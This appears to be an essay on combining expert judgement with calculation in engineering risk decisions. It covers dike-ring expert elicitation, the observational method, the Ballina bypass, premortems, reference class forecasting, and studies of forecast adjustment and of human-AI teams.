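Much of the Netherlands lies below the water levels that the sea and rivers can reach. In 1953 a flood there killed more than 1,800 people. A ring of about 50 dike sections surrounds each low-lying area, and the ring fails if any section does. If each section had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the ring's chance would be about 1 in 200. But the sections face the same storms, so their failures aren't independent, which makes the real calculation much harder.

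Cooke and Slijkhuis's *Expert Judgment in the Uncertainty Analysis of Dike Ring Failure Frequency* describes a study of one dike ring, the Hoeksche Waard. The computer model of the dikes had about 300 uncertain inputs. The team picked the ones likely to matter most and asked 17 experts about 40 quantities, in separate interviews of three or four hours each. These quantities included extreme sea levels, the flow of the Rhine, and how far the computer's predictions would be from reality.

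The team cared about water more than 4 m above normal but had no measurements of it, so they based the seed questions on occasions when the water had reached about 2.5 m. They ran the models for those conditions and compared the predictions with gauge records, which gave 47 seed questions. Nobody had made these comparisons before.

One model, Zwendl, predicts local water levels from the state of the sea and the river. Fifteen of the 17 experts thought its predictions were as likely to be too high as too low. But at the Dordrecht gauge, the water had exceeded Zwendl's prediction by 17 to 57 cm on five of six occasions, and the sixth prediction was almost exact. Results at other gauges were similar. It turned out that nobody had calibrated the simplified version in use, although engineers had calibrated the original program almost thirty years earlier. Cooke and Slijkhuis considered this the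 study's most important result for engineers, because it meant that earlier calculations had probably understated the danger.

The weighting worked less well than the seed questions did. At least 13 of the 17 experts had a calibration score of 0.0001. The weighted combination scored 0.4, compared with 0.05 for equal weights, but it depended heavily on one expert. It still put Zwendl's typical error at zero, because almost all the experts it could include believed that. Weighting can favour experts who give suitably wide ranges, but it can't add a correction that none of the heavily weighted experts thought of.

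The low scores are also partly a result of how the questions were counted. Six or seven measurements from one gauge tend to share the same error, so they aren't independent tests. When the team counted the 47 questions as nine independent ones, most experts passed.

*Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (Brown and Aspinall, 2004) applied the same method to old British embankment dams. Internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of a dam, can make the dam fail, and the government wanted to know how often inspectors should visit. Eleven experts answered 11 seed questions and 63 others. They estimated that, without intervention, the fastest 2% of failures would take less than a day from detection, and the slowest 2% about four months. But when dam professionals described real incidents in a separate questionnaire, they thought 75% would have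 taken longer than four months to cause failure. Nobody knows which estimate was right, because engineers had intervened in those incidents.

In an earlier round the British experts had also rated each other. Some who were well respected scored poorly on the seed questions, and some who seemed hesitant scored well. Brown and Aspinall say this is common among specialists, since confident people often impress their colleagues but give ranges that are too narrow. The organisers wanted to keep a majority, so they chose a cut-off that left six of the eleven experts with some weight. This made the result easier for the group to accept, but the weights no longer depended on performance alone.

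### Earthquake hazard: the range of informed opinion

Earthquake specialists usually follow a different procedure. In the 1980s, two research programmes produced very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up to find out why, reported in 1997 that much of the disagreement came from how the programmes had handled experts and uncertainty, rather than from the science.

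SSHAC's procedure has four levels of increasing effort. At the highest, a panel of specialists reviews the data in a series of workshops and questions scientists who defend the models they favour. Each panel member then draws a logic tree whose branches are alternative models, and gives each branch a weight. Members must evaluate the whole field impartially rather than advocate their own theories. A facilitator combines the trees, and independent reviewers follow the whole process. The aim is to capture the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold.

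Cooke and Goossens classify this as a census of opinion. They quote the guidance that, if one of five panel members holds an outlying view, the facilitator might give that person a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5 to represent the wider community properly. Cooke's method would give the same person most of the weight if they had answered the seed questions well.

A regulator who must show that a decision considered every serious theory has good reason to choose SSHAC's procedure. Cooke's method often gives one expert all the weight, which would be hard to defend to the other specialists. But SSHAC's census of expert opinion can't detect an error that the whole community shares. A census of the Dutch experts would have shown wide agreement that Zwendl was unbiased.

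The earthquakes that matter come thousands of years apart, but this is less of an obstacle to finding fair seed questions than defenders of the census approach could claim. One of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed was on earthquake hazard in Canterbury, New Zealand, and its 12 experts answered 14 seed questions. Performance weights had a calibration score of 0.93 on those questions, and equal weights had 0.64. Both scores are good, so the panel would have lost little by using equal weights. The test was still worth doing, because nobody could have known this beforehand.

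### Can a belief be wrong?

Hartford and Baecher (2023), in *Poorly-informative priors in geotechnical risk analysis*, accept that two people can give different probabilities for the same event and both be "right", because each number reports a personal belief. But someone who hires a consultant wants the consultant's beliefs to match how often events happen. Hartford and Baecher ask how anyone could check this against the performance of real structures, especially their failures.

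Checking an expert's estimates for consistency doesn't require knowing the outcome. An engineer who gives a dam a 2% chance of failing by internal erosion and a 1% chance of failing from any cause has made a mistake. The Boston experts made this kind of mistake when they gave minimum and maximum values closer together than their 50% limits. Consistency is a weak test, though, because consistent estimates can still be far from the truth.

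To check expert opinions against outcomes, Hartford and Baecher propose a Bayesian procedure that treats an expert's opinion as a piece of information whose credibility the decision maker has to assess. Suppose one expert thinks the dams in a certain group each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, another thinks 1 in 1,000, and the owner at first finds them equally credible. Fifty dams then stand for 30 years without a failure. The chance of this is 86% if the first expert is right and 22% if the second is, so the owner should now think there is about a 79% chance that the first expert is right. If exactly one dam had failed, the owner should think there is about a 72% chance that the second is right. Thirty years of records from fifty dams would therefore shift the owner's opinion but not settle which expert is right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

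Engineers can learn faster by checking their predictions of the steps that lead to a failure, because these steps happen more often than failures do. Between 1992 and 2002, British owners reported lowering about ten reservoirs a year as a precaution against internal erosion, and about three more a year in an emergency. An expert who predicts how often erosion will lead owners to lower a reservoir can check that prediction within a few years. Predictions about the final steps, from a serious leak to a breach, remain almost untested because owners intervene.

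Engineers can also use calculations to supply the answers to seed questions. In *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability*, Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues (2019) asked six French levee specialists for the probability that each of 30 imaginary levees would slide, and compared the answers with computer simulations. The specialists' 90% ranges contained the simulated value only 40% to 67% of the time. This shows how well the specialists could predict the simulation results, but a real levee may contain a weak seam that the simulation leaves out.

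The French team had no such calculation for internal erosion, scouring by the river or water flowing over the top, so they used the weights from the sliding questions for those too. Someone who is good at judging when a slope will slide may know much less about erosion, and the team had no seed questions to test for this.

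## How should judgement and analysis be combined in one decision?

An engineer often has an expert's estimate and a calculated value for the same quantity but needs a single figure. Judgement can refine the result when the two figures are fairly close and each draws on information the other lacks. It can also expose a gross error when they are so far apart that one is probably wrong. These two uses require different arithmetic.

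### Refining an estimate and catching a mistake

Suppose the engineer wants to know the height at which the embankment on soft clay would fail. From the one-line rule and from experience of other banks in the district, the engineer judges it to be 5.1 m. A detailed analysis of possible slides gives 4.0 m. Past comparisons suggest that the errors of such judgements have a standard deviation of 1.0 m, and those of such calculations 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average weights each figure in proportion to one over its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

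weight of judgement = (1/1.0²) / (1/1.0² + 1/0.5²) = 0.2

combined estimate = 0.2 × 5.1 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 4.2 m

standard deviation of the combination = 1/√(1/1.0² + 1/0.5²) = 0.45 m

Judgement has helped only a little. With a safety factor of 1.5, the engineer would build to 2.8 m instead of 2.7 m.

Even this gain disappears if the two figures share their errors. The rule and the detailed analysis both use the measured strength of the clay, so a testing device that reads too high raises both heights. Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* warns that such biases correlate the errors of different predictions. If σj and σc are the standard deviations of the judgement and the calculation, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

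weight of judgement = (σc² − ρσjσc) / (σj² + σc² − 2ρσjσc)

At a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero, so the best estimate is the calculation alone. The engineer's judgement can improve the estimate only if it draws on evidence that the calculation doesn't use, such as the heights at which contractors saw other banks on the same clay begin to crack.

If the calculation had given 9 m, the gap between the two estimates would have been 3.9 m. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.5²), or 1.12 m, so the gap would be 3.5 standard deviations. Ordinary errors would produce a gap that large about once in 2,000 cases. An engineer who applied the weights anyway would get 8.2 m, still with a standard deviation of 0.45 m, because that formula doesn't depend on the gap. A safety factor of 1.5 would then allow a bank 5.5 m high, which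 would probably slide. The engineer should look for a mistake instead, such as a strength in the wrong units or a misplaced minus sign like the highway engineer's.

A judgement that doesn't improve the estimate can still reveal a mistake. If the errors in the judgement and the analysis have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates falls to 0.87 m, and the gap becomes 4.5 standard deviations. Shared errors push both estimates the same way, so they can't explain why the estimates differ. A hand calculation for Sleipner A would have exposed the error in the computer model, even though it would not have improved a correct one.

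Both uses depend on the standard deviations, and engineers usually underestimate their own errors. If the true standard deviation of the judgement is 2.0 m, its weight should be 1/17, and a calculation of 9 m is 1.9 standard deviations away. An overconfident engineer will therefore move good calculations too far and raise too many alarms. A record of past predictions is a better source for these figures than the engineer's own opinion, and Cooke's weights are based on the same idea.

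### Estimating before seeing the answer

The comparison works best if the engineer writes down an estimate before seeing the calculation. Kahneman and Klein explain that a high number brings high examples to mind, so people estimate from a biased sample of cases. An engineer who has just read "9 m" will more easily remember tall banks on firm ground. If this moves the judgement halfway to 9 m, from 5.1 m to about 7 m, the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard deviations and the mistake may go unnoticed.

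Estimating first has a drawback, because people then hold on to their own figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who use AI advice, cites research by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. Moving 50% would usually be rational when the advice is independent. The embankment engineer should move 80% of the way from 5.1 m to 4.0 m, because the calculation is more accurate than the engineer's estimate. Moving 30% would leave the estimate at 4.8 m. It is therefore safer to combine the figures by arithmetic, or to have a colleague combine them, than to let the engineer choose a figure by feel after seeing both.

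### The observational method

Sometimes neither judgement nor calculation can settle the matter before construction, but the engineer can build in a way that allows for being wrong. Peck's lecture *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969) set out eight steps for this, which might apply to the embankment as follows:

1. Explore the ground enough to know its general pattern, here with the ten borings.
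2. Work out the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable ones, such as uniform clay and clay with a weak seam.
3. Design the bank for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure and calculate the expected values, for example that pegs at the foot of the bank will move outwards by 30 mm.
5. Calculate the same values for the worst conditions.
6. Decide in advance how to respond to every foreseeable departure, for example by stopping work and piling earth against the foot.
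7. Measure what happens during construction.
8. Change the design to suit the actual conditions.

Engineers rely mainly on judgement in steps 2 and 6, and on analysis in steps 4 and 5. Peck thought that engineers who did not imagine "all possible eventualities" and prepare for them would be following the method in name only.

*The Observational Method* (O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, 2026) draws on projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald to set out conditions for using the method safely. Engineers must be able to get the critical readings reliably and act on them in time, the ground and structure must not be prone to sudden collapse, and everyone involved must support the method. Most of these conditions are about time. Suppose the foot of the bank can move 100 mm before a slide begins, could move 5 mm a day in bad conditions, and the contractor needs six days to bring in the earth. The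 bank could move another 30 mm in that time, so the engineer has to act before the movement exceeds 70 mm.

Some projects don't allow enough time to fix a problem. At Limehouse Basin in London, designers based a temporary retaining wall on the most probable soil properties, but a trial indicated that the wall could fail within seven days, too soon to carry out a remedy. In some tunnels at Heathrow airport, the lining could have collapsed suddenly, and engineers could not reliably measure the stress that would have warned them.

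A third case, also at Heathrow, is more worrying because nobody foresaw it. Tunnelling rapidly cracked the concrete columns of a multi-storey car park when the ground had moved only 5–10 mm. Two apparently similar car parks moved more but suffered no significant damage. The damaged one had stiff columns joined rigidly to isolated foundations and to the first floor, so it couldn't adapt to small sideways movements. Monitoring works only if somebody has thought of the right thing to monitor and has enough time to respond.

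Engineers also disagree about which conditions to assume at the start. In Peck's third step, the engineer designs for the most probable conditions. O'Brien and colleagues think this is usually a mistake, because a soil specialist, a structural engineer, the owner of a nearby building and the contractor will seldom agree on what is most probable. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the tunnelling engineer Alan Muir Wood, who observed that starting from the most probable conditions usually costs more than starting cautiously.

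Suppose a cautiously designed bank costs £10 million and rarely needs changes, while a bank designed for the most probable conditions costs £7 million and has an even chance of needing a remedy. The cheaper design is worth choosing only if the remedy costs less than £6 million, including the cost of the weeks when the site stands idle.

O'Brien and colleagues instead use a method they call progressive modification. They start with values close to the cautious ones in design codes, then relax the design in stages if the readings support it. Before each change, an independent checker reviews the measurements with the project team. The method keeps most of the savings from good ground without making the first stage depend on the ground being good. However, the evidence for it comes from case histories by engineers who use it, and nobody has compared matched projects with and without it.

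The method also has a commercial weakness. Singapore requires contractors to prepare a cautious design and a most probable one for deep excavations, and to have both checked and approved before work starts. Contractors on fixed-price projects are often reluctant to pay for the second design and the extra monitoring, because ground conditions may never allow them to use that design.

### The Ballina bypass

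The method rescued one large project, the Ballina bypass, the Australian road whose poor settlement predictions led to the trial embankment. The University of Newcastle's *Digging for soft soil infrastructure solutions* reports that the road sank 6.5 m at one stage, compared with 0.2 m in the original designs. The 0.2 m may refer only to settlement after the road opened, since it is hard to believe that anyone expected a high bank on some of Australia's deepest soft soils to sink so little in total.

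In *Innovation on the Ballina Bypass*, an interview published by SMEC, an engineering firm that worked on the road, Kelly explains how the builders coped. They filled the embankments quickly, close to the limit of stability, and used instruments to warn them before a slide. They also used a vacuum to draw air and water out of the clay, which works like extra weight on the ground without the risk of a higher bank. The firm says this cut construction from an expected 15 years to about three and a half. Kelly says the A$560 million project finished on budget and six months early.

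It's unclear how successful this was because Kelly doesn't give the cost of the remedies, which the budget may already have allowed for. Without that figure, we can't tell whether better investigation at the start would have been cheaper.

Readings also need interpretation. The Centre for Geotechnical Science and Engineering reports that the vacuum-treated embankment settled more after construction than engineers expected, and that their assessments had explicitly ignored the water pressure in the clay. Settlement may slow because the clay has almost finished compressing or because the remaining water is escaping slowly. Measuring the water pressure helps distinguish the two, but engineers often leave it out because fitting both pressure and settlement with one model is difficult.

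The Centre recommends using Bayesian methods to update the original prediction as measurements come in. In the simplest case, this uses the same weights as the embankment estimate. Suppose the designers predicted 100 cm of settlement with a standard deviation of 30 cm, and the first year's readings point to 140 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The combined estimate is 128 cm, with a standard deviation of 17 cm. The contractor can then add a temporary layer of earth to squeeze out more water before laying the road surface.

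On a neighbouring section of the highway, the designers planned for this from the start. *Woolgoolga To Ballina Pacific Highway Upgrade* describes a target of at least 70% confidence in the ground treatment, with monitoring and prepared remedies such as extra fill or more waiting time. In effect, they accepted up to a 30% chance that the first design would fall short. That is reasonable for settlement, which happens slowly and can be corrected with more fill, but it would be reckless for a sudden slide.

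### Imagining that the project has failed

Peck's method requires engineers to think of failures in advance, and a premortem is a quick way to help them do it. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the team goes over its plan, and the facilitator asks everyone to imagine that the project has been a disaster. Each person has two minutes to write down the reasons. The facilitator then collects reasons from each member in turn, starting with the leader.

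For the embankment, the list might include a forgotten drainage ditch, a strength test that reads too high, a contractor who adds fill faster than the drawings allow, and an unusually wet autumn. The engineer can then look for the ditch on old maps, check the testing device and write a maximum filling rate into the contract.

Kahneman and Klein give two reasons to expect a premortem to work. People think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain, and organisations gradually suppress doubts once they commit to a plan. The second reason seems stronger for engineers. In a premortem on the Florida footbridge, everyone with doubts would have been asked to name a way the joint could fail, so nobody would have had to volunteer an objection. Everyone writes before anyone speaks, so the leader's answer can't change what the others have written.

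The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. In Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington's 1989 experiments, which Kahneman and Klein cite, people who imagined an outcome as certain gave more reasons for it. More reasons need not be better ones, and the experiments did not measure whether projects turned out better. Kahneman and Klein cite no trial that did. A premortem takes perhaps half an hour, so it doesn't need to work often to be worth doing, but somebody still has to judge which of the reasons it produces justify another boring.

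### Scoring one aspect at a time

A general impression can influence how people judge every detail. An engineer who likes a design because it is elegant may also rate its stability and cost too favourably. After his assessments of officer candidates proved worthless, Kahneman redesigned an interview for army recruits to reduce this problem. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits, scored each trait before moving to the next, and only then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. He recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the new interviews predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old ones, though still far from perfectly. The intuitive overall rating did as well as the sum of the six scores.

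Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony applied the idea to business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). In their method, a team chooses the aspects that matter before it looks at the options. Different people then assess each aspect from the facts, as independently as possible, and the team discusses the assessments one at a time. Nobody gives an overall view until the team has discussed every assessment.

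An engineer could use this to choose between a low bank, a higher bank built in stages with drains, and a road on piles. Different people would assess stability, settlement, flooding and cost, without first hearing which design the chief engineer prefers. Stability should be a minimum requirement rather than one score added to the others, because a low cost does not make up for a bank that slides. The other scores should decide between the designs that meet the requirement.

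Support for this method comes mainly from research on hiring, where structured interviews predict job performance better than free conversation. Choosing an embankment is different because some aspects of a design depend on each other. Building in stages improves stability but delays the road, so people who assess these separately must at least assume the same building programme.

### Starting from the record of similar projects

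The methods above mostly examine the project itself. Kahneman and Tversky called this the inside view, and recommended also taking an outside view, which asks how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, developed this into reference class forecasting:

1. Find a group of past projects similar to the planned one.
2. Work out how far each project's result differed from its forecast.
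3. Adjust the new forecast according to that distribution and the risk the owner will accept.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2002 that costs exceeded the estimates in about nine out of ten of 258 transport projects, by an average of 28%. In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped the British government turn such records into standard additions to cost estimates. The guidance for roads was to add 15% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 32% for an 80% chance. For rail projects the additions were 40% and 57%. A council with a £10 million estimate for the embankment and its road would set aside £11.5 million or £13.2 million.

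Edinburgh's trams were an early test of reference class forecasting. Reviewers used it in 2004 to raise the planners' estimate for one line from £320 million to £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, or roughly £630 million in the earlier prices. The route had changed, so the comparison isn't strict, but the adjustment seems to have been in the right direction and much too small. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on real projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than the usual project management methods.

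Choosing the reference class still takes judgement. The embankment could be grouped with all roads, with roads on soft clay, or with the four banks on the same flood plain. The narrower classes are more relevant, but an average of four projects varies a lot, much as ten borings do. Peter Love, a construction researcher, and others dispute the size of the overruns Flyvbjerg reports. An overrun measured from an early budget includes changes that the client asked for later, while one measured from the signed contract is usually much smaller. An engineer who uses a reference class should therefore check that its forecasts date from the same project stage as the new one.

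### Do combinations beat the model or the expert alone?

Several studies have compared combining judgement and analysis with using either alone. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) combined simple statistical models with managers' predictions in five business forecasting situations. In all five, the combination predicted better than either the model or the manager alone. On average it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in the results than the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from about 56% to 65%. They suggested weighting the two equally as a rule of thumb.

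Equal weights would not suit the embankment. Averaging 5.1 m and 4.0 m gives 4.55 m with a standard deviation of 0.56 m, which is larger than the calculation's 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, a simple average beats the better source only when the other source's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times as large. Blattberg and Hoch's managers and models were presumably closer in accuracy than that. In the old software projects, the human estimates were much better than the models' estimates, and averaging the two was worse than using the human estimates alone.

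Companies more often let people adjust a model's answer. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers over 60,000 sales forecasts from four British-based companies, where staff adjusted an average of 75% of the computer's forecasts. At one company, the review meetings took about 80 person-hours a month. In three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

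The size and direction of an adjustment mattered a great deal. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones had little effect and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think a large change takes some courage, so people usually make one only when they have a good reason, such as a coming sales promotion. People often seemed to make small changes to show that they had done some work. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people adjust more forecasts early in a meeting and leave later ones unchanged when they are tired.

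Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments in the three companies were in the wrong direction. For example, if the model predicts sales of 600, a manager raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 to 70. If the forecasters had made no upward adjustments, they would have improved accuracy by over 20 points instead of 3.6. Optimism seems to be the main reason upward adjustments did worse, and it could also lead an engineer to raise the calculated strength of a wall.

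The large adjustments helped because people had reasons for them. A manager who banned small changes might just get bigger ones with no better reasons, so these results don't justify such a ban.

The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to do badly, with upward adjustments raising its average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, which they deliberately set above the sales they expected. Engineers can easily confuse quantities in the same way. A design calculation often uses a cautious strength for the clay, while an experienced colleague may be giving a best guess of when the bank will fail. Averaging the two figures makes sense only if both are estimates of the same thing.

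Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found less encouraging results. People's adjustments improved the computer's forecasts for just over half of the products. Large downward changes still helped, and upward ones were still more likely to do harm. The researchers found little evidence that people made good use of information the computer lacked, and people often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for people's usual bias improved them.

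The consequences of errors matter as well as accuracy. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Saravanan Kesavan, Tarun Kushwaha and Dayton Steele report a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, in which 24 merchants handled more than 17,000 products. Letting merchants override the forecasts used by the stock-ordering program raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with automation alone. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of old forecasts, because the company ran both systems. It also shows why accuracy and profit can differ, since running out of a valuable part costs more than keeping a cheap one too long. Engineers face a similar imbalance, because a bank built 20 cm lower than stability requires costs far less than one that slides.

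The largest body of recent trials concerns people working with AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to the summary of their figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

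The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on newer, generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI alone. That comparison is also demanding, since a company would have to know beforehand whether people or AI would do better. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this is only a correlation. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers did only small checks of that work. Few of the tasks resembled designing a structure, but the pattern fits the arithmetic, as a weaker partner helps only if it gets a small enough weight or does a different job.

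### Who should have the last word?

Kahneman and Klein only partly agree on this. Kahneman tends to see resistance to formulas as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the formulas. They agree that formulas should decide some matters, such as personal loans, where replacing loan officers' judgement made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. They also agree that people must supervise any formula that replaces judgement, in case conditions change. Such supervision is difficult because people become less vigilant when a machine is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias.

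In 1954, Meehl described the best reason for overruling a formula, which is knowing a decisive fact that it leaves out. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does nearly every week, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the formula. However, people think they have found such exceptions far too often. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters had a ready explanation for almost every movement in a sales graph, including random ones.

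For an engineer, a broken leg is a specific fact that the calculation leaves out and that would change the decision, such as a trench that a utility company dug last week at the foot of the bank. A general feeling that the program is too pessimistic doesn't count, although it may be a good reason to look for a mistake. It is usually better to put the fact into the calculation than to change the answer. The spare-parts merchants did this when they changed the forecast and left the ordering to the program. Similarly, an engineer who distrusts the clay at one end of the site can enter 17 kPa instead of 20 and run the analysis again. Colleagues can then see what the engineer assumed and argue about it.

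Engineers should need more evidence to override a calculation when doing so adds risk than when it reduces risk. Vaughan's rule that a hunch may stop a shuttle launch but never justify one suits most structures. Suppose stopping work for a day costs £20,000, and the engineer's hunch has a one in 50 chance of preventing a slide that would cost £2 million. The expected saving is £40,000, so it is worth stopping. The same hunch wouldn't justify spending £200,000 to rebuild the bank. To build higher than a calculation allows, the engineer should need measurements, as in progressive modification, and the agreement of an independent checker. The designer of the Florida footbridge had neither when he judged that the cracks were safe.

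When a calculation and a judgement address the same routine question, a record of both can show which to rely on. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for adjusting forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. An engineering firm could record the calculated settlement, the engineer's override and the reason each time, then add the measured settlement a few years later. If the overrides are closer to the measurements in 15 cases out of 20, the firm has good reason to trust them, since chance alone would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time. Such a record is much harder to collect for slides and collapses.
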